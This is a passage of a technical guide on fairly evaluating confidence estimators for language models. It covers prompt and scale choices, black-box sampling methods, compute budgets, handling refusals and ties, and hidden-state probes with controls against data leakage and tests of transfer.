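5. **Repeat the ranking** with the human labels on the audit sample and with a second grader on the full test set. The second grader should come from another model family or work in another way, and the evaluator should choose it before seeing any results. If the winner changes, the comparison has not settled which method is better.

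The measured error rates can also correct an accuracy figure. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe such a correction, with intervals that allow for the limited number of human labels. If *p* is the share of answers the judge accepts, *q*₁ the share of right answers it accepts and *q*₀ the share of wrong answers it rejects, the corrected accuracy is

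$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

For a judge with *q*₁ = 0.9 and *q*₀ = 0.8 that accepts 62% of answers, this gives an accuracy of 60%. The correction is unstable for a poor judge because its denominator, Youden's J, is then close to zero. Fiedler also shows that using one model's error rates to correct another's accuracy can reverse which of them appears more accurate. The formula cannot be used to identify which individual labels are wrong, so it cannot correct an AUROC.

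### Answer length as a baseline estimator

Every results table should include answer length as an estimator. Its score is the negative word count of the stored answer, so shorter answers count as more confident. If the table includes sampling methods, it should also include the average length of the samples, with the same budget as the other methods that use them.

The evaluator should decide whether higher values of a score indicate correct or incorrect answers before seeing the correctness labels. None of the AUROCs in *The Illusion of Progress* is below 0.5, although several are within 0.02 of it. Weak scores would normally produce AUROCs on both sides of 0.5, so the direction of some scores may have been chosen using the labels.

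If answer length predicts correctness well under the main grader but much worse under human labels, the grader is biased and its ranking of estimators is unreliable. If length predicts equally well under human labels, it is a real signal on that dataset, and an estimator that needs more compute has to beat it to be worth using. Computing AUROC within bands of similar answer length shows whether an estimator adds anything beyond length, because the AUROC of one that only tracks length will fall towards 0.5 as the bands get narrower.

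## Running prompt and sampling methods

Methods that need only text leave many choices to the evaluator, such as the wording of the request for confidence, the scale for the reply and the number of samples. Careless choices make these methods look weak next to a carefully trained probe, and choices tuned on the test questions make them look too strong.

### Choosing a prompt before the test

The evaluator should write a few candidate prompts before seeing any results, pick one on a separate development set, and only then run the test. Recent papers offer several prompts to start from:

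- a short answer followed by a number between 0 and 1, which is the direct prompt in *BAS* (2026),
- the *k* most likely answers with probabilities that add up to 1, also from *BAS*,
- ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the scale, from *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026).

The prompt with ten phrases includes the model's earlier answer, so it already fits the rule that every method scores the same stored answer. The other two prompts make the model produce new answers, so the evaluator has to reword those prompts to make the model rate the stored answer, either alone or beside competing answers.

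Suppose there are six candidate prompts and 200 labelled development questions from the same source as the test. The evaluator picks the prompt with the highest AUROC on the development questions, then runs all six on the test questions. The results table shows the chosen prompt's test result and the range across all six, for example "0.74 (0.66 to 0.77 across six prompts)".

Reporting 0.77 instead would be a mistake, because the best of several results is partly due to luck. If all six prompts had a true AUROC of 0.75 and their measurements had independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.03, the highest measured AUROC would average about 0.79. Testing the prompts on the same questions correlates their errors, which makes this bias smaller but doesn't remove it.

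The budget sheet should list the 200 labels and the six prompts. The evaluator can also name one default prompt in advance and report its result for users without labels. The other methods should get a similar number of attempts on the same development questions.

Two prompts can have the same AUROC and still give very different scores to individual answers. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, propose a measure of this. For each question, they take the prompts that led to answers with the same meaning and compute the standard deviation of their confidence scores. They then average the standard deviations over all questions and subtract the average from 1. An answer that gets 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 under three prompts has a standard deviation of 0.08, so it contributes 0.92. A method that always gives 0.8 would have a perfect score of 1, so this measure is useful only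 alongside AUROC.

### How the scale changes stated confidence

Most prompts ask for confidence as a number from 0 to 100, but models use few of these numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on exam questions, school mathematics and questions about common misconceptions. Each model's three most frequent values made up 78 to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 in 68% of cases, and 79% of the answers in those cases were right.

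Compared with a confidence scale from 0 to 100, a scale from 0 to 20 lowered ECE by 0.02 to 0.04 for all six models. Dai and Wang also measured metacognitive efficiency, which is how well confidence separates right from wrong answers relative to the model's performance on the task. Averaged over those six models and a seventh, it was 0.76 with the 0 to 100 scale and 0.82 with the 0 to 20 scale. The gain persisted at three temperatures for two models, and with two other wordings for GPT-5.2.

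These results justify including a 0–20 scale among the candidates, but they don't show that it improves AUROC, because Dai and Wang don't report AUROC for each scale. Their efficiency measure also splits confidence into high and low at a threshold of 0.9 or 0.95. On a 0–5 scale, only the top value exceeds either threshold, which may partly explain why that scale did worst, at 0.70.

Confidence scales with unusual ranges gave worse results. When the scale ran from 60 to 100, with 60 meaning no confidence, the models still answered near the top, and GPT-5.2's efficiency fell from 0.92 to 0.69. On a scale from 3 to 38, up to 21% of a model's replies were clearly outside the range.

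How the prompt explains the confidence scale may also matter. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 200 private multiple-choice questions to 15 models, three times each. The prompt defined 100 as certain, 50 as a coin flip and 25 as a random guess among the four options. When a question had an answer no model could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day, models tended to report 25% confidence, even when they guessed right much more often than that. Nearly all the confidence scores from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were close to 25 or between 80 and 100.

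Its Brier score was 0.367, while a model that guessed at random and always gave 25 as its confidence would score 0.1875. The two best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103. ffrench-Constant and colleagues used only one wording, so their results can't show whether the explanation caused the replies of 25 or how the 15 models would rank under another prompt. An evaluator could find out by running the same prompt with and without the sentence about guessing.

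### Twenty-four black-box methods compared

*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) is the broadest recent test of text-only methods. It sorts 24 methods into five categories.

| Category | Methods tested | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalization | 4 | Confidence that the model states in numbers or words |
| Sampling | 11 | Agreement among several responses |
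| Explanation | 3 | Reasoning chains, or explanations for each option |
| Multi-agent | 2 | Discussion or argument among copies of the model in different roles |
| Hybrid | 4 | A combination, such as stated confidence and agreement |

Wang and Zhang's target models were Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. The questions came from three open-ended datasets (TriviaQA, HotpotQA and CoQA) and the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. For each dataset, they set aside 50 questions for tuning and tested on 500 others. Sampling methods used five samples at temperature 1.0, and the other methods ran at 0.1. By default, the models reasoned before answering.

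This table gives averages over the four models for the leading methods and a few simpler ones. A dash means the method was not part of that test.

| Method | AUROC, open-ended | ECE, open-ended | AUROC, multiple-choice | ECE, multiple-choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one reply | 0.722 | 0.235 | 0.758 | 0.173 |
| VPD, one reply | 0.771 | 0.141 | 0.795 | 0.089 |
| TopK, five replies | 0.820 | 0.119 | 0.848 | 0.106 |
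| VPD, five replies | 0.825 | **0.086** | 0.844 | **0.060** |
| Semantic entropy | 0.761 | 0.156 | 0.692 | 0.166 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.783 | 0.151 | – | – |
| DiNCo | 0.817 | 0.127 | – | – |
| SteerConf | **0.826** | 0.162 | 0.765 | 0.099 |
| UF Calibration | – | – | 0.856 | 0.120 |
| T3 | – | – | **0.858** | 0.134 |

Several leading methods make the model consider rival answers. TopK prompts the model for several answers (two in this test) and a confidence for each. VPD prompts it for a full set of probabilities that add up to 1 and, on open-ended questions, includes "None of the above". DiNCo lowers the confidence in an answer if the model also gives high confidence to answers that contradict it, then averages the result with agreement across samples. T3 has the model write an explanation for every option before it rates them. UF Calibration multiplies a measure of certainty about the question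 by a measure of how firmly the model sticks to an option.

SteerConf uses the variation between prompts as a signal. It asks the same question under several prompts that push the model towards caution or boldness, and multiplies three numbers:

$$C = \mu \times \frac{1}{1+\sigma/\mu} \times a$$

μ is the mean stated confidence, σ is its standard deviation, and *a* is the share of prompts that led to the most common answer. If five prompts give confidences of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, then μ is 0.8 and σ is 0.09. If four of the five answers agree, the score is 0.8 × 0.90 × 0.8, or about 0.58. The method can fail when a model responds too strongly to the cautious prompts, which Wang and Zhang suspect happened with GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini's ECE on TruthfulQA was 0.25, compared with 0.02 to 0.08 for the other three models.

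None of the 24 methods was best in every setting. SteerConf had the highest AUROC on open-ended questions, but VPD with a single reply scored higher on multiple-choice questions. The method with the highest AUROC on open-ended questions also varied by target model. It was SteerConf for the two Qwen models, VPD with five replies for DeepSeek-V3.2, and TopK with five replies for GPT-5-mini.

Small gaps in the table mean little, so SteerConf's lead of 0.001 over VPD is effectively a tie. The methods also didn't all score the same answers. The 11 sampling methods shared one set of answers, but the verbalization methods scored answers from their own prompts, and SteerConf and the five-reply methods chose among several answers. ECE is even harder to compare, because the 50 tuning questions were available for converting many of the sampling scores to probabilities. GPT-5.1 judged the answers to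 the open-ended questions, and it is from the same family as one of the target models.

### Settings for sampling methods

Sampling methods need four settings, which the evaluator should fix in advance or choose on the development set.

The number of samples limits how finely a method can rank answers. With five samples, the share that agrees with the stored answer can take only six values. Wang and Zhang varied the number of samples for Qwen3-4B and found that the AUROC of sampling methods generally rose with more samples, while that of verbalization methods fluctuated without a steady gain.

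Temperature should be 1 if the shares are meant to estimate the model's own probabilities. If the goal is only to rank answers, another value may work better, and the evaluator can compare two or three on the development set. The stored answer can come from a lower temperature than the samples, as long as this is the same for every method.

The rule for grouping answers can change a score as much as the samples do. In the Suez example, the ten samples gave an entropy of 0.80. If the rule doesn't match "1869" with "It opened in 1869", it could split the seven samples that gave that year into groups of four and three, which would raise the entropy to 1.28. For numbers and option letters, exact matching usually works once the extra words are removed. For sentences, the evaluator needs a helper model to group the answers, and should read perhaps fifty of its decisions to check whether it joins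 different answers or splits equivalent ones.

The choice of helper depends on which differences matter. Embedding models give similar texts similar vectors, so "The canal opened in 1859" and "The canal opened in 1869" can look almost identical. An entailment model is more likely to detect the contradiction. In the tests by Wang and Zhang, the four best pure sampling methods all used an entailment model and averaged AUROCs of about 0.78 on open-ended questions. Two methods based on embedding similarity averaged 0.765 and 0.771. Semantic entropy also used the entailment model but reached only 0.761, so how a method combines the comparisons matters too. All methods that need a helper should use the same one.

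### Plotting AUROC against tokens

Wang and Zhang rate the computation each method needs as low, medium or high but report no token counts. A plot of AUROC against tokens per question would be more useful. The horizontal axis should be logarithmic, because ten samples can use ten times as many tokens as one reply. The token count should include those used to generate the stored answer and to run any helper model.

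Written tokens usually cost more than read ones, so the evaluator has to weight them more heavily. Suppose one written token costs as much as five read tokens, the question has 200 tokens, and the model writes 1,000 tokens for its reasoning and answer. A request for confidence adds 20 read tokens and 10 written ones.

| What the evaluator pays for | Tokens read | Tokens written | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
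| One reply with a stated confidence | 220 | 1,010 | 5,270 |
| A stored answer and one follow-up request for confidence | 1,420 | 1,010 | 6,470 |
| Ten replies, each with a stated confidence | 2,200 | 10,100 | 52,700 |
| A stored answer and ten samples | 2,200 | 11,000 | 57,200 |

Ten samples therefore cost almost eleven times as much as one reply with a stated confidence. If the budget covers only that one reply, no money is left for sampling after the stored answer. With the larger budget, sampling should be compared with ten replies that each state a confidence. To score the stored answer, the evaluator can include it as one of the ten, add up the confidences of the replies that agree with it, and divide by ten.

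Results from Wang and Zhang suggest that asking for a confidence in every sample is a strong baseline. On open-ended questions, the best pure sampling method used six responses (the stored answer and five samples) and averaged 0.783. Five replies that each stated a confidence averaged 0.808 with the plain prompt and 0.825 with VPD. The methods scored partly different answers, so this isn't a clean test, but asking for the confidences takes little extra compute and seems worth trying.

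When the model answers without reasoning, however, sampling a five-token answer uses 225 units and a follow-up request for confidence uses about 275, so the two methods can be compared at a similar budget even when that budget is small.

The evaluator can draw 20 samples per question once and reuse them for every point on the plot. For the smaller sample sizes, the evaluator computes the score from random subsets of 2, 5 and 10 samples and averages the AUROC over many subsets of each size. A method is a poor choice if another one has a higher AUROC with the same amount of compute or less.

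### Refusals and unreadable scores

Every method sometimes fails to produce a score, and the evaluator needs rules for this before the test. These rules cover the common cases:

| Failure | Rule |
|---|---|
| The model gives no usable answer | Drop the question for every method, as when answer extraction fails |
| The confidence is missing or outside the scale | Ask once more, count the extra tokens, then use a fallback score |
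| The confidence is a range such as "85–90" | Use the midpoint |
| One of the samples is a refusal | Count it as disagreeing with the stored answer |
| The helper model can't compare two answers | Treat them as different |

A clear prompt prevents some of these failures. In a pilot by Dai and Wang, about 8% of the confidences were ranges or not whole numbers when the prompt didn't ask for an integer.

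Simply dropping the failures flatters a method that fails on hard questions. Suppose a model gives ten answers, six right and four wrong. Method A scores all ten. Method B fails on two answers that A happens to rank badly. (The scores are invented.)

| Answer | Truth | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 2 | Right | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 3 | Right | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 4 | Right | 0.60 | 0.80 |
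| 5 | Right | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 6 | Right | 0.30 | Failed |
| 7 | Wrong | 0.65 | Failed |
| 8 | Wrong | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 9 | Wrong | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| 10 | Wrong | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The AUROCs depend on how the evaluator treats answers 6 and 7:

| Answers included | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Those each method could score | 0.83 | **0.87** |
| The eight that both could score | **1.00** | 0.87 |
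| All ten, with failures scored 0 | **0.83** | 0.77 |

B wins only when A has to rank the two hard answers and B doesn't. Scoring only the common items gives every method the same test, but it removes the hard answers, and one unreliable method can shrink the test for all the others. The result on all items should be the main one because it shows what a user would experience. The common-items result and each method's failure rate should be reported beside it.

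When a method returns no confidence for an answer, the fallback score should match what the user would do with that answer. If the system sends all such answers to a person, the fallback should be the lowest possible score. This can raise a method's AUROC if its missing confidences are mostly on wrong answers, which is fair because the user also benefits when those answers go to a person.

Published studies often leave this treatment unclear. Wang and Zhang tested on 500 questions, so every accuracy should be a multiple of 0.2%. But the accuracy of Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA with the plain confidence prompt was 48.45%, which requires a different number of questions, such as 235 right out of 485. The accuracies for five-reply VPD and TopK on the same dataset, 53.00% and 52.40%, fit 500 questions. Some methods therefore probably lost questions that others kept.

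ffrench-Constant and colleagues state that they score each refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence, since leaving refusals out would favour models that refuse hard questions. Many refusals came from models that declined to reproduce copyrighted text. But the sample sizes in their results table count only the responses that weren't refusals, so the published scores may leave the refusals out. This could affect the ranking. GPT-5 Nano refused 112 of 600 times and had a Brier score of 0.133, ahead of GPT-5 with low reasoning effort at 0.141. If those scores do exclude refusals, adding them back at the expected 0.1875 would bring both models to about 0.143.

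The same rule would help a badly calibrated model. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a Brier score of 0.227, so each refusal scored at 0.1875 would improve its average. Refusals given a fallback score can improve or worsen a model's average, which is another reason to report the refusal rate separately.

### Tied scores and models that always answer 90 or more

Because models repeat a few favourite numbers, many right and wrong answers have the same stated confidence. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, and never states a confidence below 95:

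| Stated confidence | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 8 |
| 95 | 20 | 12 |

A randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one with probability 60/80 × 12/20 = 0.45, and the two tie with probability 60/80 × 8/20 + 20/80 × 12/20 = 0.45. Counting each tie as half a win gives an AUROC of 0.675. Software would give 0.90 if it counted ties as wins and 0.45 if it counted them as losses, so the evaluator should test the code on a small example like this one.

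A model that always reports a confidence of 90 or more should stay in the comparison, since its scores can still carry information about which answers are right. If it gives the same number every time, its AUROC is correctly 0.5. Rescaling the scores from 90–100 to 0–100 would not change the AUROC. The evaluator should fit any recalibration on labelled development answers.

Breaking ties with another signal, such as agreement among samples, creates a new method with its own budget. This may be worthwhile, but the evaluator should still report the original method with its ties in the table. The evaluator should also report the share of right–wrong pairs that tie, because ties limit what a user can do with the scores. In this example, a user who wants to keep only the 50 most confident answers has to choose among 68 that all have a confidence of 100.

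## Training and testing hidden-state probes

To test a hidden-state probe, the evaluator has to choose a token, a layer, a regularization strength and a training set, rather than tune a prompt. Careless choices often raise a probe's score, because information about the test answers can leak into training, whereas they usually lower the score of a text-only method.

### The recipe in order

The recipe starts from the same stored answers that every other estimator scores. Suppose there are 4,000 questions with one stored answer each.

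1. Split the questions into 2,000 for training, 500 for development, 500 for recalibration and 1,000 for the test, keeping related questions together.
2. Run the target model over each prompt and stored answer, and save the hidden state of every layer at one stated token.
3. Label the answers with the main grader.
4. Fit a regularized linear probe on the training answers, once for each layer and regularization strength.
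5. Choose the layer and strength on the development answers.
6. Recalibrate the chosen probe on the recalibration answers.
7. Freeze everything and run the test once.

The budget sheet should show 3,000 labels for this probe, since the development and recalibration labels shape it too.

The second step needs only one pass through the model. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) ran each of three open-weight models over the chat-formatted prompt followed by the model's own answer. It saved every layer's hidden state at the last token of the prompt, for a before-answer score, and at the last token of the answer, for an after-answer score. It lost about 2% of one model's responses when memory ran out. Long responses are the most likely to fail this way, so an evaluator should rerun the failed responses or drop them for every method.

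The rule for choosing which token to probe must not use the correct answer, because a user won't have it. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) points out that probes do better at the tokens that match the correct answer, but that finding these tokens requires the correct answer and often a helper model. The paper instead probes the last token of the first sentence, by which point models have often stated their answer.

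Probes should be trained and tested on labelled answers that the target model wrote. *PARALLAX* (2026) describes a problem with MedHallu, a medical dataset whose answer pairs GPT-4 generated with the reference answer in its prompt. A direction computed from the hidden states for these pairs reflects agreement in surface wording, so it provides little information about errors that a model makes by itself.

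For the fit, let *z*ᵢ be the hidden state for answer *i* after rescaling each of its numbers, with means and standard deviations from the training answers only. As before, the probe is a logistic regression,

$$\hat p_i = \sigma(w \cdot z_i + b), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

and training chooses *w* and *b* to minimize

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[y_i \log \hat p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-\hat p_i)\bigr] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

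where *y*ᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The last term penalizes large weights, and a larger λ makes the probe simpler. Many programs ask instead for a number *C* that works the other way round, so a small *C* means a strong penalty. *PARALLAX* tries four values of *C* from 0.001 to 1 and picks one by cross-validation.

A linear probe is a sensible default. *Grounding Probes* (2026) argues that a probe with several layers can compute the target itself, which makes it hard to separate what the hidden states contain from what the probe adds. That matters less to someone who only wants good scores, but a larger probe also has more parameters to fit with the same labels. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a linear probe with a small neural network on two reasoning models and found no consistent advantage for the network.

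One simple way to recalibrate a probe is to divide *w* · *z* + *b* by a single number *T*, the temperature, before applying σ. If the probe's scores are too extreme, the best *T* is above 1. Dividing by *T* doesn't change how the probe ranks answers, and choosing *T* takes few labels. The evaluator should choose it using answers that weren't in the training set, because a probe fits its training answers better than it will fit new ones.

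### Leaks that raise the score

A leak gives the probe information during testing that it wouldn't have in actual use. The last row below describes a problem that can mislead in the same way, though it isn't strictly a leak.

| Problem | How it shows | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The same fact or a paraphrase is on both sides of the split | The score changes when related questions stay together | Split by person, source document or original question |
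| The test set decided the layer | The whole procedure scores above 0.5 on shuffled labels | Choose on development data only |
| The stored state includes later tokens | The state changes when someone edits the later text | Check the index and print the token |
| The probe has learned topic or difficulty | A classifier on the question text does nearly as well | Report that classifier beside the probe |

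Random splits can greatly inflate a probe's test score. ScientistQA, a dataset used in *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), has several questions about each scientist. A random split puts questions about the same scientist in both the training and test sets, so a probe can learn which scientists the model gets right. One probe's AUROC was 0.904 with a random split and 0.730 with a split by scientist.

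The leak also made the first probe and a second one look nearly equal on Llama. With the random split, the first scored 0.904 and the second 0.917. With the split by person, they scored 0.765 and 0.908.

Sometimes a leak lowers the score. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) reports a case with pairs of nearly identical examples that had opposite labels. When a random split separated the pairs, a probe at one layer got only 24% of the held-out examples right, far below chance. Keeping each pair together raised this to 56%. (That probe predicted whether a text conflicted with the model's memory, but a correctness probe could fail in the same way.)

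In other datasets the split hardly matters. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) tested probes that detect corrupted reasoning, using both ordinary folds and folds that kept all variants of a problem together. The AUROCs from the two kinds of folds differed by at most 0.003 for each of five models.

A leak can still distort results even if it barely changes AUROC. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, trained probes on several attempts at each mathematics problem. When they split the data by attempt, 97.6% of the validation attempts were at problems that also appeared in training, yet AUROC was less than 0.01 higher than when they split by problem. But for the 4-billion-parameter model, the difference between the probe's miss rates on two kinds of failure grew from 0.037 with the split by problem to 0.085 with the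 split by attempt, which put it above the 0.08 threshold they had set in advance for a difference to count.

Choosing the layer on the test set inflates the probe's score, just as choosing the best of several prompts there does. Suppose a model has 40 layers, none of which holds information about correctness, and the test set has 200 right and 200 wrong answers. Each layer's AUROC then has a standard error of about 0.03. If the layers' errors were independent, the highest of the 40 AUROCs would average about 0.56 instead of 0.5. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real bias is smaller, but also searching over token positions and regularization strengths increases it.

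The same rule applies to transfer tests. In an earlier version of their paper, Xi and colleagues chose layers partly using development questions from two datasets that they also used to test transfer. When they later excluded these questions from the selection, the choice for one model stayed the same, while the other model's probe moved to a neighbouring layer with a different regularization strength.

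Hooks, the pieces of code that copy hidden states out of a running model, are easy to get wrong. If a reply contains an answer followed by a stated confidence, a hook that saves the hidden state at the last token gives the probe access to the stated confidence without raising an error. *The Mask Is Not the Model* (2026) warns that when a model lets later tokens leak into earlier positions, the fault improves the metrics researchers use to choose a model. To check a hook, the evaluator can change all the text after the intended token and confirm that the saved state stays the same up to rounding.

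Indexing errors can also hurt a probe. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* describes a program that added the start-of-text marker twice, and a probe on Mistral then scored 0.534, about chance. In Subhnil and colleagues' work, padding shifted every reading to an earlier token, by up to 512 positions. In about half the attempts, the reading meant for the final reasoning step came from an earlier step. Printing the text around twenty saved positions would reveal either mistake.

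### Four controls

To test the procedure, the evaluator shuffles the training and test labels at random, repeats every step including the choice of layer, and should get an AUROC near 0.5. *The Model's Tell* (2026) ran this control on probes that detect whether a model is about to leak its instructions, and reported AUROCs between 0.500 and 0.521 for three models. The paper reports the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC, which can't be below 0.5, so chance would produce values slightly above 0.5.

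The evaluator should run the shuffled-label control twice, once with a separate random label for each question and once with a random label shared by all questions about the same scientist. Suppose the split has put questions about one scientist in both the training and test sets. With separate labels, the training labels don't predict the test labels, so the control comes out at 0.5 despite the leak. A probe that recognizes the scientist will score above 0.5 when the questions share a label.

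*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) describes a control that exposed a flawed data split. The control comparison should have contained no signal, but the probe's AUROC was close to 1.0 because identical or nearly identical hidden states had ended up on both sides of the split. Keeping these duplicates on the same side removed the problem.

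A classifier trained on the question text alone can test whether a probe has only learned which questions are hard. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses logistic regression on weighted counts of words and word pairs. The paper treats a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if the probe is more accurate than both this classifier and a rule that always predicts the more common label. A probe that fails this test can still be useful, but its user could match its accuracy without the model's weights.

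The other text control is a classifier trained on the answer text, including any visible reasoning, with the same labels as the probe and a similar amount of tuning. It is the text-only, labeled entry in the two-by-two table of access and labels, so the measured effect of access depends on how good this classifier is.

The last control is a learning curve, which repeats the comparison with different numbers of labels. These AUROCs are invented:

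| Labels | Answer-text classifier | Hidden-state probe |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| 500 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| 2,000 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

An evaluator who used only 500 labels would conclude that hidden states add nothing, but with 2,000 the probe is ahead of the text classifier and still improving, while the classifier has nearly stopped improving. Each row should average results over several random subsets, since a single sample of 125 answers can easily be unrepresentative. All choices for a row must also be made using only that row's labels. A probe trained on 125 labels, with its layer chosen on 500 more, has used 625 labels, so it is fairer to choose the layer by cross-validation within the 125.

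### Eleven text features against a large probe

Subhnil and colleagues provide a strong test of the answer-text control. They collected 144,000 attempts at 35,854 hard mathematics problems from each of two Qwen3 reasoning models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Their probe was a transformer with 15 to 17 million parameters that predicted whether an attempt's final answer was right. It read two layers' hidden states at every step of the reasoning.

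Its strongest competitor without hidden states used eleven features of the reasoning text, including how often sentences checked earlier work or backtracked, where the final answer appeared, and the number and average length of the sentences. Gradient-boosted decision trees turned these features into a score. The table gives AUROCs on problems that weren't in the training data.

| Detector | 4B model | 8B model |
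|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on the eleven features | 0.755 | 0.738 |
| Boosted trees on the eleven features | 0.778 | 0.773 |
| Hidden-state probe | 0.814 | 0.809 |

The probe led the trees by about 0.035 for both models, and the intervals excluded zero. But Subhnil and colleagues had decided beforehand to credit the hidden states only if the lead was at least 0.05, so this result did not qualify. The probe's leads over the logistic regression, 0.059 and 0.071, would have qualified. The conclusion about hidden states therefore depended on the choice of text classifier, even with the features and labels fixed.

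Adding the probe's score to the text features raised the trees' AUROC by about 0.04, to 0.815 and 0.813. The probe alone scored almost exactly the same, so it seems to have captured most of the information in the eleven features, plus a little more. The misplaced readings may also have lowered the probe's score. Subhnil and colleagues did not rescore it with corrected positions, so the study doesn't show how much a correct reading would add.

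The probe was well calibrated overall, with ECEs of 0.014 and 0.024, but it scored many wrong attempts too high. Subhnil and colleagues generated many continuations from points along each wrong attempt to estimate whether the model could still have reached the right answer. On the 8B model, the probe gave a score of at least 0.5 to 47% of the wrong attempts that stayed recoverable to the end, and to 81% of those in which a particular step had ruined the chance of a right answer. Wrong attempts were only about a sixth of the data, so these errors had little effect on overall calibration.

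They also trained a probe on the 4B model to locate the step that ruined an attempt. It came within two steps of the right place in 46.3% of cases. A rule that used only the attempt's length, always guessing the same fraction of the way through, came that close in 46.9%.

### Three tests of transfer

All the scores so far come from test questions that resemble the training questions. Three further tests show what happens when something changes:

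- **New dataset, same domain.** Train on one set of factual questions and test on another.
- **New domain.** Train on factual questions and test on, say, mathematics.
- **New target model.** Apply the recipe to a model that had no part in developing it.

In the first two tests, the evaluator keeps the rescaling, weights, recalibration and any threshold fixed. The evaluator should report AUROC and ECE, then recalibrate on a small, stated number of labels from the new source and report ECE again. If this corrects the calibration, a user may need only those few labels to use the probe on the new source.

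A new target model normally requires a new probe, because the dimensions of two models' hidden states don't correspond. Their number can also differ. Qwen3-14B has 5,120 per token and Ministral-3-8B has 4,096, so a probe trained on one can't be applied to the other. This third test therefore checks whether the training procedure transfers. The evaluator keeps the token rule, the relative depth of the layer and the number of labels, retrains the probe on the new model's answers, and compares it with a probe whose settings were chosen by a full search on the new model. Xi and colleagues selected layers separately for those two models and chose about 60% of the depth in both, which suggests that relative depth may be a good starting point.

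*Grounding Probes* avoids the mismatch by reading the hidden states of a fixed observer model as it processes the target's text. The probe's inputs keep the same meaning when the target changes, although the new target may make different kinds of errors. The observer counts as a helper model.

### A probe trained on trivia questions

Xi and colleagues ran the most informative of these transfer tests. They trained a linear probe for each model on answers to about 10,000 questions from TriviaQA and chose its settings on other TriviaQA questions only. The probe read the token just before the answer, so its input covered the model's reasoning but not the answer itself. They then tested it on three more sets of factual questions and on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. These are the results for Qwen3-14B:

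| Test set | Accuracy | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, probe | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73 | 0.178 | 0.015 | 0.948 |
| EntityQuestions | 0.27 | 0.529 | 0.014 | 0.913 |
| NQ-open | 0.44 | 0.436 | 0.078 | 0.826 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 0.07 | 0.661 | 0.075 | 0.704 |
| MATH-500 | 0.94 | 0.045 | 0.398 | 0.864 |

On the three other factual sets, the probe remained far better calibrated than the stated confidence, even though accuracy fell from 73% to as low as 7%. On MATH-500 its ranking transferred but its probabilities did not. An AUROC of 0.864 is well above the 0.638 of the stated confidence, but an ECE of 0.398 means the probe's scores were far from the model's accuracy of 94%. (The low ECE of the stated confidence there proves little, since a model that always claims to be nearly certain looks calibrated when it's nearly always right. Both figures also cover only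 the 70% of responses with a readable confidence.)

On SimpleQA-Verified, the hardest set, the probe's Brier score was 0.076. That is worse than the 0.062 from giving every answer a confidence of 0.066, the model's accuracy on that set. A user without labels wouldn't know that accuracy, but the comparison shows how little the probe's probabilities add here, even if the probe is called "calibrated".

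Some of the good calibration also depended on which probe Xi and colleagues happened to select. Forty configurations were practically tied with the best on the TriviaQA development data. The worst of these had an ECE of 0.079 on EntityQuestions, 0.164 on NQ-open and 0.132 on SimpleQA-Verified. These errors are still much lower than those of the stated confidence, but roughly two to six times the published values. An evaluator can report this range with little extra work, because the probes already exist.

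The probe seems mainly to detect which questions the model can answer. Xi and colleagues sampled ten responses to each question and kept only the questions with both right and wrong responses. Within a question, the probe ranked right responses above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.650, compared with 0.637 for how often the answer appeared among the ten. A classifier trained on the question text would help show how much of the overall AUROC requires hidden states. The probe also failed to detect confident misconceptions. In a separate multiple-choice test, its score averaged 0.67 when the model chose the same wrong answer in every order of the options.

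Transfer was much weaker in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025), where linear probes and more elaborate detectors were close to random outside their training data, even between similar question-answering tasks. *ICR Probe* (2025) reports intermediate transfer, with AUROCs of at least 0.66 on datasets its probe wasn't trained on. The four factual sets that Xi and colleagues used share a prompt, a grader and a short answer format, which probably made transfer easier. Their result is good evidence for that setting, but it doesn't justify assuming that a probe will transfer to a new one.

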